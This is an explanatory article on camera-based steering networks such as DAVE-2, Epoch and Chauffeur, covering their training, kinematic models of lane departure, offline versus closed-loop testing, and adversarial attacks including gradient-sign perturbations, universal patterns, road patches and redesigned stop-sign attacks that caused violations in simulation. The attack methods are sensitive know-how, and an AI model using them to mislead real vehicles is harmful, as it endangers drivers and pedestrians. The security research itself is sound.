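# How camera-based steering networks fail under adversarial inputs, debris and roadblocks

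## How a network learns to steer from camera images

A steering network is a neural network that takes camera images as input and outputs a steering angle. In the older approach to driving software, one module finds the lane markings and other vehicles, another plans a path, and a controller follows it. A steering network replaces these separate steps with a single calculation, and engineers set its parameters by training the network on recordings of people driving.

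The idea of training a network to steer from camera images goes back to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network). The network had 30 internal units and took input from a low-resolution camera and a coarse range finder. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) credit ALVINN with showing that a trained network can steer a car on public roads. A blog version of the paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, claims only a first proof of concept that one might do so some day. In 2003 the American defence research agency DARPA funded DAVE, a model car half a metre long that steered through cluttered yards and crashed about every 20 metres. Two of DAVE's engineers joined NVIDIA in 2015 and began DAVE-2, a successor for real roads that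 NVIDIA later renamed PilotNet. *Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) describes PilotNet as the basis of most end-to-end driving networks of its time.

### One image through DAVE-2

A computer represents a camera image as a grid of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel. DAVE-2 takes 30 images a second from one camera behind the windscreen and processes each one independently.

Software first crops the image to a wide strip below the horizon, where the road is, so anything outside the strip has no effect on the steering. Other groups crop similarly. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) ran steering networks on a 1:16 scale car and cut the top 100 rows from images 240 rows high. The strip then goes into the network as three layers of numbers, one for brightness and two for colour, and a normalisation step rescales them by a rule that training does not change.

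Five convolutional layers follow. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights (adjustable numbers) across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results, so the sum is large wherever the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, such as an edge at a certain slant. Each layer applies many such grids. The sums from each grid form a map, and the next layer applies its own grids to these maps to detect combinations of patterns. In DAVE-2 the first three layers use 5×5 grids and move them two pixels at a time, which roughly halves the width and height of the map at each layer. The last two use 3×3 grids and move them one pixel at a time.

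Three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every value in the previous layer, reduce the maps to a single number. The network has about 250,000 weights. Its designers intended the convolutional layers to extract features and the fully connected layers to act as the steering controller, but they acknowledge that training does not clearly separate the two roles.

NVIDIA's network outputs 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres. This value is zero on a straight road, negative for left turns and positive for right turns, so a right-hand bend with a 50-metre radius gives 0.02. NVIDIA chose this form because it does not depend on the car. Other groups use the steering-wheel angle, the much smaller road-wheel angle (the angle of the front tyres), or either of these scaled to run from −1 to +1, so errors in different units cannot be compared without conversion.

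DAVE-2 learned to steer without being programmed to find lane markings. To learn what it relied on, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, traced which regions of an image produced the strongest responses through the network's layers. They found lane lines, the lower edges of other cars and, where the road had no paint, parked cars or the grass verge. They then shifted only those regions sideways in 200 test images. The steering output changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background. The test used recorded images rather than a moving car, but it shows that the steering depends on a limited set of visual cues, which someone could alter or an object could cover.

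### Training on human driving

Behavioural cloning means training a network to reproduce human drivers' steering from camera images recorded as they drove. NVIDIA recorded video and steering together, and had about 72 hours of data by late March 2016. Most of the road driving was in central New Jersey, and the recordings covered sun, rain, fog and snow. NVIDIA kept only stretches where the driver stayed in a lane, sampled ten images a second, and included a higher proportion of curves than real roads have so that the network would not be biased towards driving straight.

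Training starts with weights that steer badly. The computer runs an image through the network, compares the output with what the driver did, and nudges every weight in the direction that shrinks the difference, over and over across the whole collection. The measure of difference, called the loss, is the mean squared error (MSE). Nadella, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism*, use it for angles in radians, and in slightly different notation it reads:

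MSE = (1/*n*) Σ (θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ)²

Here θᵢ is the driver's steering angle for image *i*, θ̂ᵢ is the network's, and *n* is the number of images. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one image wrong by 10 degrees counts as much as a hundred images wrong by 1 degree. The formula has no term for lane edges or for obstacles in the lane, so an error that would put the car into a barrier counts the same as an equal error on an empty road. Where some drivers swerve left and others right, the squared error is smallest for an angle in between.

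Recordings of good driving contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. When a network trained only on these recordings drifts slightly, the camera captures a view that was not in the training data, and the network drifts further. To supply examples of recovery, DAVE-2's recording car carried three cameras side by side. The left and right cameras recorded what the centre camera would have recorded had the car been off to one side, and the engineers paired those images with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. They simulated other shifts, and all rotations, by warping the image from the nearest camera.

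*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small wheeled robot, steered by an early network, that followed a path for a few tens of metres and then wandered off. The team suspected that the network could correct a sideways shift but not a wrong heading. They added rotated images with matching steering corrections to the training data, and the robot then stayed on the path.

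The warping assumes that everything below the horizon lies on flat ground, so it distorts whatever stands up from the road, such as cars and poles. NVIDIA reported in 2016 that this distortion did not seriously harm training. But its tests measured lane-following, and the warping would also distort a crate lying in the lane.

In road tests with a safety driver, DAVE-2 steered about 98% of the time on a typical drive in Monmouth County, New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also steered for 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without a takeover. NVIDIA assumed in its simulator tests that each takeover lasts six seconds. If takeovers on the road lasted as long, the safety driver would have taken over about once every five minutes on the typical drive.

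### Epoch and Chauffeur

Most researchers who attack steering networks have no NVIDIA test car, and many use models from a public contest. The online school Udacity released driving video with the steering angle recorded for each image. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019) describes the task as predicting that angle from the images alone. The dataset has 33,808 training images and 5,614 test images, recorded at 20 per second.

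Two entries recur in later experiments. Tian and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, give their ranks and designs:

- Epoch came sixth. It is one convolutional network and uses single frames, so its output depends on the current image and nothing else.
- Chauffeur came third and uses a sequence. A convolutional network reduces each image to a set of features, and a second network with a form of memory (an LSTM, for long short-term memory) computes the angle from the features of the previous 100 images.

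Chauffeur's window holds 100 images, or five seconds of driving at 20 images a second. A single corrupted image is a small part of the input, but it stays there for five seconds.

Studies that name the same network often test different versions of it. Epoch's trained weights were not public, so Tian and colleagues trained their own copy from its author's instructions and got an MSE of 0.10, compared with the reported 0.08. The name "DAVE-2" covers even more variation. The version that Islam, Chowdhury and colleagues built for a simulator in *Vision-Based Navigation of Autonomous Vehicle in Roadway Environments with Unexpected Hazards* (2019) has nearly 8 million weights, about thirty times as many as NVIDIA's. Nearly every experiment on "DAVE-2" tests a version that someone rebuilt and trained on their own data.

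Sources disagree about Chauffeur's reported error. Tian and colleagues list it as an MSE of 0.06. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, list 0.058, but as a root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the MSE. Both groups take an output of 1 to mean 25 degrees, so an RMSE of 0.058 is a typical miss of about 1.5 degrees, while an MSE of 0.06 would be about 6 degrees. The smaller error is more likely, because Ul Haq and colleagues measured an RMSE of 0.092, or 2.3 degrees, when they ran Chauffeur themselves. The 25-degree scale is also an interpretation. Ul Haq and colleagues took it from Tian and colleagues and could find no other statement of the unit.

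### What a steering angle leaves out

DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur output only steering, so they cannot brake. In NVIDIA's Lincoln test car, adaptive cruise control handled speed, and on the scale car of Stocco and colleagues, the throttle was fixed at a setting that gave at most 5 km/h. Good steering may still get a car past debris that covers half the lane, but if a roadblock closes the whole road, no steering angle avoids it, and another system or a person has to brake.

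Such a network also gives no measure of confidence in its steering commands. When Bojarski and colleagues fed DAVE-2 a picture of a forest with no road, the first two layers of feature maps contained mostly noise. The remaining layers compute a steering command from noise just as they do from a road, so an output of zero could come from a straight road or from an image with no road at all.

Engineers can add an uncertainty estimate to a steering network. Stocco and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same image through the network many times (64 in their simulator, 16 on the physical car) and randomly switches off part of the network each time. The spread of the outputs serves as the uncertainty estimate, which something else in the car still has to act on.

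### Designed inputs, unfamiliar inputs and how researchers test them

Two kinds of input can make a network steer wrongly, and they are easy to confuse. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately optimised to make the network give a wrong output. An out-of-distribution input is one that is unlike the training images, whether or not anyone designed it.

Before the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, NVIDIA's car drove poorly when conditions differed from the images used to tune it. The team had recorded those images on the demonstration course in unusually rainy weather, and the car drove worse when the sun came out. As the show approached, the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the track, and the car failed to stay in its lanes. The team fixed the problem by retraining the network on the spot with images of the new light and surroundings.

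Debris and roadblocks, like the banners, usually cause errors because they are unfamiliar to the network. Islam and colleagues argue that a hazard absent from the training images, whether intentional or unintentional, can produce a wrong steering angle. Someone who drags a barrier across a lane means to stop cars, but has not designed its appearance to fool a particular network, so the barrier is still an unfamiliar object to the network. More training images may therefore fix the problem with barriers, but an attacker who optimises an object's appearance against a network can often do so again after retraining.

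Attacks differ in what the attacker has to know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its weights, and can calculate how a change in any pixel would change the steering. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only feed in images and observe the outputs. Stocco and colleagues use "black-box" differently, applying it to ordinary fog, blur and noise, which involve no attacker.

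Steering networks can be tested in an open or closed loop. In an open-loop test, the network receives recorded images, and researchers measure its prediction error by comparing its output with the recorded steering. The output does not move the vehicle. In a closed-loop test, the output steers a real or simulated vehicle and so changes the next image, and the test can show the vehicle leaving its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues call these offline and online testing. NVIDIA's 2016 simulator closed the loop with recorded video. It calculated where each command would have put the car, warped the next frame to match, and counted a failure when the car was more than a metre off centre.

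### From steering angles to trajectories

By 2020 NVIDIA had switched its network from outputting a steering angle to outputting a short future path. This newer kind of end-to-end driving network is called a trajectory planner. The training target was a line of 100 points spaced a metre apart, and a separate controller steered the car along the path the network produced. Bojarski and colleagues gave three reasons for the change. The same steering angle produces different paths depending on the vehicle, the road surface and the slope. A single angle gives no information about where the car is heading next. An angle is also hard to combine with a separate obstacle detector, whereas software can check a path against the position of an object.

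A path made only of positions does not specify how fast to drive it. *Autonomous Vehicle Control* reports that some networks built on DAVE-2's design already predicted acceleration along with steering, and a planner can also set speed by attaching a time to each point. A network that plans both path and speed can in principle stop for a roadblock. An attacker has to distort its whole path and get the result past the controller and any obstacle check, so error figures measured on Epoch or Chauffeur do not directly apply to it.

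## How a wrong steering angle becomes a crash

Whether a wrong steering angle takes a car out of its lane depends on the size of the error, how long it lasts, the car's speed and the room in the lane. It also depends on whether the network steers back once the next images arrive. Many attack studies measure only the size of the error, in degrees, on recorded images. Converting degrees into metres requires a model of how a car moves, and the results from two simple models can differ by a factor of more than twenty.

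### The off-track formula

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, printed billboards designed to mislead steering networks, and they needed a threshold above which an error counts as dangerous. They chose the angle that would put a car one metre off track, the same distance at which NVIDIA's simulator counted a failure. They calculated the distance as

d = v · i · sin(α′ − α)

Here *v* is the speed in metres per second, *i* is the time interval in seconds, α is the correct steering angle and α′ is the network's. In the paper's example, a car travelling at 40 mph covers 3.58 metres in 0.2 seconds. Multiplying that distance by the sine of 16.24 degrees, which is 0.28, gives one metre. The roadside test used a speed of 20 mph and an interval of 0.33 seconds, or ten frames of video, which together raised the threshold to 19.8 degrees.

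The formula is correct for a car that already points 16.24 degrees away from the direction of the road. A steering error only turns the front wheels, and the car's heading changes gradually as it rolls forward. The formula also leaves out the length of the car and the gearing between the steering wheel and the front tyres, although Zhou and colleagues describe the angles in the Udacity training data as steering-wheel angles.

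### The same error in a bicycle model

The kinematic bicycle model is a standard simplification that treats the two front wheels as one, treats the two rear wheels as one, and assumes that the tyres do not slip. Let δ be the road-wheel angle in radians and *L* the wheelbase, which is the distance between the axles. For small angles, the heading changes at a rate of vδ/L, so after *t* seconds the car points vδt/L away from its original direction. Its sideways speed is *v* times that angle. Adding up the sideways speed over time gives the sideways distance:

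y = v²δt²/(2L)

The figures below are calculated, not measured. They use an assumed wheelbase of 2.8 metres and an assumed steering ratio of 15:1, so turning the steering wheel 15 degrees turns the front tyres one degree.

An error of 16.24 degrees at the steering wheel is then 1.08 degrees at the tyres. At 40 mph, this moves the car about 4 centimetres sideways in 0.2 seconds, whereas the off-track formula gives a metre. Moving 1.1 metres would take a full second at the same error. Even 4 centimetres is an overestimate, because the wheels turn instantly in the model. If the steering wheel turned steadily and reached the full error at the end of the 0.2 seconds, the car would move a third as far.

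If 16.24 degrees is instead the road-wheel angle, the car would have to follow a circle with a radius of less than 10 metres at 40 mph. That requires a sideways acceleration of more than three times gravity. Ordinary tyres on dry asphalt provide roughly one times gravity at best, so the car would slide. At the tyres' limit, the sharpest possible swerve moves a car 20 centimetres sideways in 0.2 seconds, so neither reading of the steering angle produces the one-metre movement.

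How long, then, must an error last? A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. Rearranging the equation gives the time it takes to use up that margin:

t = √(2Ly/δ) / v

At 40 mph, a 16.24-degree steering-wheel error must last 0.91 seconds to move the car sideways by *y* = 0.9 metres. That is about 27 images in a row for a camera taking 30 a second. An error lasting a single image moves the car about a millimetre.

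| Steering-wheel error | 20 mph | 40 mph | 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5° | 4.7 s | 2.3 s | 1.3 s |
| 5° | 3.3 s | 1.6 s | 0.9 s |
| 10° | 2.3 s | 1.2 s | 0.7 s |
| 16.24° | 1.8 s | 0.9 s | 0.5 s |

*Calculated time for a constant error to move the car 0.9 metres sideways on a straight road.*

Doubling the speed halves the time available. At a fixed speed, it takes four times the steering error to halve it.

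These times apply only if nothing corrects the error, and they count only the period in which the error lasts. After a brief error ends, the car keeps the heading that the error gave it. After 0.2 seconds of the 16.24-degree error, the car has moved only 4 centimetres sideways, but it points 1.4 degrees off the line of the road. If the network then held the wheel straight, the car would reach the edge of the lane about two seconds later. A network that works properly steers back when the lane appears at a slight slant in the image. NVIDIA's early robot probably lacked this ability.

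The same equation applies when the network fails to steer around an obstacle. At 40 mph, a car whose steering wheel turns by 16.24 degrees needs 1.2 seconds and 21 metres of road to move 1.5 metres sideways, before it begins to straighten up. A network that starts steering less than 21 metres from debris will hit it even if its final steering angle is correct.

The off-track formula overestimates the effect of brief steering errors but can underestimate that of long ones, because its distance grows in proportion to time while the bicycle model's grows with the square of time. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) set a threshold of 2.5 degrees on the grounds that such an error takes a car one metre off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h, which is almost exactly the distance the off-track formula gives. In the bicycle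 model, the car moves 26 centimetres in that time if the 2.5 degrees are at the steering wheel and 3.9 metres if they are at the tyres. A threshold in degrees is therefore hard to interpret unless the study specifies which angle was measured.

### How errors compound

A steering network that drifts into views missing from its training data tends to drift further. Researchers call this compounding error, and *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) treats it as a general weakness of behavioural cloning.

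Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on this process in 2010. Suppose a learner copies an expert and, in the situations the expert encountered, chooses the wrong action with probability ε at each step. As *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) states their result, the learner's total reward over *H* steps falls short of the expert's by at most the order of εH². If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the shortfall would be only on the order of εH.

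*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains where the square comes from. The first mistake happens at step *t* with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). A learner that cannot recover from it loses all H−t+1 remaining steps.

Suppose a steering network has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake on each image and drives for 100 images, or five seconds at 20 images a second. If its mistakes were independent, it would get 0.1 images wrong on average. If it got every image wrong after its first mistake, it would get 4.9 wrong on average, and 18.8, almost four times as many, over 200 images.

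The result describes the worst case. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), the bound is tight for decision problems with only three states, meaning that some problem that small reaches it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can avoid the squared term without further assumptions. Ordinary lane-keeping is more forgiving than these constructed problems because a car 10 centimetres off centre still has both lane lines in view, and training data like DAVE-2's includes examples of recovery. A steering network is also slightly wrong on nearly every image, while the theorem counts each action as right or wrong, so the theorem cannot be used to predict how many metres a car will drift. It does show that a low error rate on the expert's path puts only a weak limit on what happens once the car leaves that path.

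### Whether error on recordings predicts driving

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compares steering models' errors on recorded images with how they drive in simulation. The researchers trained 45 models in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and saved each one at several points during training. They measured each saved version's error on the recorded images, then had it drive 25 trips through a simulated town. The models controlled only the steering, while an automated expert with full knowledge of the map and traffic controlled the throttle and brakes.

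In a town and weather that the models had not trained on, the correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a strength of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Steering error therefore accounted for about 15% of the variation in success (0.39 squared). The team left out the half of the models with the worst recorded error, which usually weakens a correlation, so the figure measures how well steering error separates reasonably good models.

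Of two models with similar recorded error, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. More training data could also raise the recorded error while improving the driving. In the training town, increasing the training data from 5 to 25 hours raised the mean squared error from 0.0005 to 0.0007 and the share of completed trips from 60% to 76%.

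Codevilla and colleagues explain part of the gap by the pattern of errors over time. Random errors to the left and right may only make the car weave slightly, while a steady bias to one side eventually causes a crash, even if the average size of the errors is the same. Adding test recordings from two side-facing cameras raised the correlation to 0.77, probably because those images resemble the view from a car that has already started to go off course. Changing the error measure helped less, with the correlation reaching 0.61 for average absolute error and 0.65 for a measure that only checked whether the model steered left, right or straight.

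Ul Haq and colleagues tested networks closer to the ones attackers usually target. They ran three entries from the Udacity contest (Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda) in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, through 90 scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic. They counted a scenario as acceptable in the open-loop test if the average error was below 2.5 degrees, and in the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The two tests gave opposite results in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda.

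In 150 cases across the three networks, the error on recordings looked acceptable but the car left its safe zone. Only twice did the error look unacceptable while the car stayed in the zone, and both times the car was just inside the limits on a road too short for the drift to grow. In one scenario the error was below one degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre.

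Some of this disagreement may come from the networks driving poorly in this simulator. They were trained on real video and failed 80% to 84% of the closed-loop scenarios. To check that the simulated images were not themselves causing errors, the team compared the networks' average errors on simulated and matching real images. These differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96% of comparisons for Autumn and Komanda, but in only 66% for Chauffeur. The 2.5-degree threshold is also open to the objection above. However, using 1.25 degrees instead changed the counts but not the conclusion, and the rank correlations, which use no threshold, were below 0.5 for all three networks.

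When the steering error averaged more than 2.5 degrees over a whole scenario, the car went off course in 74 of 76 cases, so a large, sustained error in an attack study is a credible warning. This finding doesn't cover brief spikes of the same size. A small average error gives little assurance that the car will stay in its lane.

A more recent comparison found that error measures predict driving performance less well when the driving is harder. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 variants of a driving model in CARLA on routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Each variant received a driving score based on the distance it completed, with penalties for collisions and other violations. The left-right-straight measure from 2018 had a correlation of only 0.22 with this score, and another measure fell from 0.64 in the earlier study to 0.56. These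 models output a path of future positions, and some also used laser range-finding, so the correlations do not apply directly to steering networks.

Aich and colleagues got a correlation of 0.69 by giving more weight to errors on images where the model's output was uncertain, as measured by Monte Carlo dropout. This supports the idea that rare, difficult moments decide how a drive ends, and that averaging over hours of uneventful road hides them. Their measure also combines several errors with tuned weights, so some of the improvement may come from the tuning.

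### Attacks that fool a component but not the car

An attack can succeed against one part of a driving system without changing the car's behaviour. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2023) demonstrated this with altered stop signs. The attack targeted an older, modular kind of driving system, in which a neural network detects objects and separate software tracks them.

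The team printed full-size signs using published attacks and filmed them from a road at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They measured how often each detector missed the sign in each distance range, then put those miss rates into a simulator in which a complete driving system approached a stop line. On average, the attacks hid the sign in about 45% of cases, but none of them made the car run the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

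The attacks mostly worked at distances where they did not prevent the car from braking in time. The system registers a sign after detecting it in several consecutive frames and drops it only after missing it in several consecutive frames. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, so the system had registered it in time to brake.

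The reported success rate could also be misleading. The most effective attack scored 71.2%, averaged over nine distance ranges. More than half of that apparent success came from the five ranges beyond 20 metres, where the same detector also missed the unaltered sign in every frame.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for a moving car. They focused on the distances at which the car still has time to stop, and weighted each apparent size of the sign within that range to match a real approach. Violations rose from zero to about 70% of runs on average. The original result also depended on the car's settings. With gentler braking, one unmodified attack caused violations at 35 mph in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. The stop-sign attacks had failed because of where and when they worked, which an attacker who understands the vehicle can correct. An existing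 attack that hides pedestrians behind a printed T-shirt pattern caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs without any redesign.

A steering network has no object tracker to remember what it detected earlier. Three things can absorb an error: the car's inertia, any limits on how fast the steering can move, and the network's response to later images. Zhou and colleagues optimised their billboard over the car's whole approach because an error in one frame might be corrected in the next.

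Attacks on lane-keeping show how the rest of the system can either limit the effect of a network's error or pass it on. In *WIP*, a 2021 work-in-progress paper, Liang, Jiao and colleagues placed a specially designed patch on a simulated road and traced its effect through OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. OpenPilot's network detects lane lines and predicts a path, a planner combines them, and a controller turns the result into steering. The car moved more than a metre sideways into the opposite lane, then returned to its own after passing the patch. When the attacker could change only 10% of the patch's pixels, the car became less stable but stayed in its lane.

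The planner made the strong attack worse. It normally relies on the lane lines when the network is confident about them and on the predicted path otherwise. The patch lowered the network's confidence in the lane lines and also bent the predicted path to the left, so the planner relied most on the output with the largest error. Liang and colleagues also cite an earlier patch attack that took a car out of a highway lane in less than a second, with a margin of 0.735 metres. An attacker can therefore sustain an error for most of a second, at least in simulation. Stocco and colleagues found that attack tests in their simulator overestimated the failures of a real small-scale car.

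### Bends and speed

Brief steering errors are more dangerous on a bend than on the straight road used for the bicycle-model figures, because the correct steering angle is no longer close to zero. A bend with a radius of 100 metres requires about 24 degrees at the steering wheel. If the network turns late and keeps the wheel straight as the bend begins, a car at 40 mph uses up its 0.9-metre margin in three quarters of a second, even without an added steering error.

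In Codevilla and colleagues' tests, the model that crashed in every trial had a steering record much like that of the model that drove well, apart from a large, brief error in a turn. They point out that such an error can cause a crash and is hard to detect in an average. Ul Haq and colleagues found that open-loop and closed-loop tests of Autumn disagreed in about 95% of scenarios on curved roads. The tests disagreed less often for Chauffeur, because it steered so badly on curves that both often detected the problem.

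In the bicycle model, the sideways distance caused by a steering error grows with the square of the car's speed. Codevilla and colleagues were therefore surprised that weighting each steering error by speed did not improve its correlation with driving success. But their expert drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and slowed down for turns, so the experiment covered a narrow range of speeds and the car went fastest where steering was easiest. It doesn't show whether weighting by speed would help on a highway.

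In the pedestrian tests by Wang and colleagues, the car had to brake rather than steer. With the same unmodified T-shirt pattern and detector, it hit the pedestrian in none of the runs at 25 mph, half of them at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph.

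## Small changes to the camera image that alter the steering

An attacker who can modify images between the camera and the network may be able to keep the steering wrong frame after frame, with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call this a digital attack because software edits the pixel values and nothing on the road is different.

### How much steering error counts

Early work on adversarial examples mostly dealt with classifiers, which assign an image to a category such as "stop sign". An attack on a classifier succeeds when the category changes. A steering network outputs a number, and almost any change to the image moves that number a little. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, define an attack on such a network as a search for the largest shift within a limit:

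maximise |f(x + η) − f(x)|, subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, f(x) is the steering output, η is the change to the image, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. To steer the car in a chosen direction, an attacker drops the absolute-value bars and either maximizes f(x + η) − f(x) to send the car right or minimizes it to send the car left.

Studies measure the size of the change, ‖η‖, in two ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ limit of 8/255 means each value can change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it depends on how many pixels change as well as how much.

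The formula doesn't include a threshold for a dangerous shift, so each study sets its own, and the choice strongly affects the reported success rate. Zhang and colleagues attacked CILRS, a network that drives in the CARLA simulator. With a threshold of 3.5 degrees, the attack succeeded on 96.3% of images. With a threshold of 28 degrees, it succeeded on 45.4%.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, counted an attack as successful if it shifted the steering by 0.3 on the Udacity scale, or 7.5 degrees if 1 means 25 degrees. They chose 0.3 partly because a path with that error, drawn on the road image, clearly turned the wrong way. They also noted that the success rates of all five of their attacks began to fall at that point, so the threshold partly reflects what the attacks could achieve.

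Most of these studies measure how far an attack shifts the steering from the network's own output on the unaltered image, so an attack that corrects a steering mistake also counts as a success.

### Why tiny changes add up

A very simple network might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight and add up the results. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. An attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, which is about 2.5 brightness steps out of 255.

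To raise the output, the attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight and darkens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change adds 0.00001, so all 10,000 together add 0.1, or 2.5 degrees on the 25-degree scale. Random noise of the same strength brightens or darkens each pixel with equal probability, so most of the changes cancel. The typical size of their sum is only √10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.001, or 0.025 degrees.

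The attack shifts the output 100 times as much as the noise, although it changes no pixel by more than the noise does. In general, the attack shifts the output by ε Σ|wᵢ|, where wᵢ is the weight on pixel *i*, while noise typically shifts it by ε√(Σwᵢ²). If the weights are equal in size, the ratio of the two shifts is the square root of the number of pixel values, so the attacker's advantage grows with image size.

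A real steering network is not a weighted sum, but it behaves roughly like one when the changes are small. The gradient of the output with respect to the image, written ∇ₓf(x), supplies the local weights: for each pixel, it gives the rate at which the steering changes as that pixel gets brighter. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method in 2014. To steer right, it sets

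η = ε · sign(∇ₓf(x))

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount and uses the gradient only to choose whether to brighten or darken it. It needs one gradient calculation per image. Stronger methods take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient at each one, because each pixel's effect on the steering changes as the image does.

Deng and colleagues used recorded Udacity images to compare an iterative version of this method with four other attacks on three networks: Epoch, a version of DAVE-2, and one other. The gradient-sign attack passed their threshold on 59%, 32% and 16% of images respectively, while the other four attacks exceeded 90% on all three networks. These percentages don't rank the methods, because the attacks could change pixels by different amounts. The gradient-sign attack could change a pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range,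 while an attack that used a second neural network to generate the changes could use up to 30%, which is not a small change.

### Results on recorded images

Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019), in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, used Udacity images to attack networks modelled on Epoch and DAVE-2. They first had the networks classify steering as left, straight or right, counting anything within about 3.75 degrees of zero as straight. For each of 300 images, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign it to each of the two wrong classes.

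On the Epoch network, every attempt succeeded with an L2 change of 0.82. Each image had 128 × 128 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 49,152 values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, a change of 0.82 would alter each value by 0.0037, slightly less than one brightness step out of 255.

The other network required an L2 change of 121.01, and Chernikova and colleagues suggest that its greater complexity made it more robust. But if its pixel values were on the same scale as Epoch's, a change of 121.01 would shift every value by more than half the full brightness range and leave little of the picture. The paper describes the altered images as very similar to the originals, only darker. This network's pixel values may have run from 0 to 255, in which case the change would be about half a brightness step per value, smaller than the one that fooled Epoch. The two figures are therefore weak evidence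 that the second network was harder to fool.

Chernikova and colleagues then attacked the steering angle itself, testing only the Epoch network on 100 images. They searched for a small change to each image that would maximize the squared difference between the network's angle and the human driver's. The squared error rose by a median factor of 2.43, by a factor of more than 20 for a tenth of the images, and by a factor of 69 in the worst case.

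These factors compare squared errors, so they look larger than the change in steering. When the squared error grows 69 times, the error itself grows 8.3 times (√69). The median image's error grew about 1.6 times. A large factor can also come from a very small starting error. The highest squared error on any image was 0.002 before the attack and 0.014 after it. Chernikova and colleagues state that the recorded angles were divided by 25, so these are errors of about 1.1 and 3.0 degrees. The image with the 69-fold increase ended at most 3.0 degrees off, so it started at most 0.36 degrees off.

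Even the 3-degree figure depends on the unit of the steering values. Zhang and colleagues treat steering values from a network trained on Udacity data as radians, which would make each of these angles 2.3 times as large. In the paper's own example, the steering shifts from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees, but the paper lists a squared error of 0.05 for that image, above the maximum of 0.014 that it reports for the whole test.

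If the angles are measured at the steering wheel, a car travelling at 40 mph with a constant 3-degree error would use up the 0.9-metre margin from the bicycle-model example in about two seconds. But the attack was designed to move the steering away from the human's angle in either direction, so it could push left on one image and right on the next, and the car might only weave. The classification attack also took about 5 seconds per image on Epoch and 25 on the other network, which is far too slow for a moving car.

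### One pattern for every frame

In *Adversarial Driving* (2021), Wu, Yunas and colleagues attacked a network while it was driving. They trained a version of DAVE-2 on about 8,000 images from Udacity's driving simulator, then altered the simulated camera images before they reached the network. The attacker chose left or right, so the steering errors pushed the car the same way in every frame.

One version of the attack applied the gradient-sign step to each frame separately. The other used software to add the same fixed pattern, called a universal perturbation, to every frame. To build the pattern, Wu and colleagues went through a recorded drive and adjusted the pattern wherever the network did not yet steer the way the attacker wanted, while keeping it within the size limit. They also tested random noise that changed every pixel by the same amount as the per-frame attack.

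At a strength of ε = 1, the per-frame attack shifted the steering by 0.478 on average over 800 attacks, the universal pattern by 0.111 and random noise by 0.002, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). The paper does not convert this scale to degrees. If 1 means 25 degrees, as Tian and colleagues assume for Udacity's road data, the shifts are about 12, 2.8 and 0.05 degrees.

| Strength (ε) | Random noise | Universal pattern | Per-frame attack |
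|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005° | 0.9° | 3.6° |
| 1 | 0.05° | 2.8° | 11.9° |
| 2 | 0.12° | 3.2° | 18.3° |
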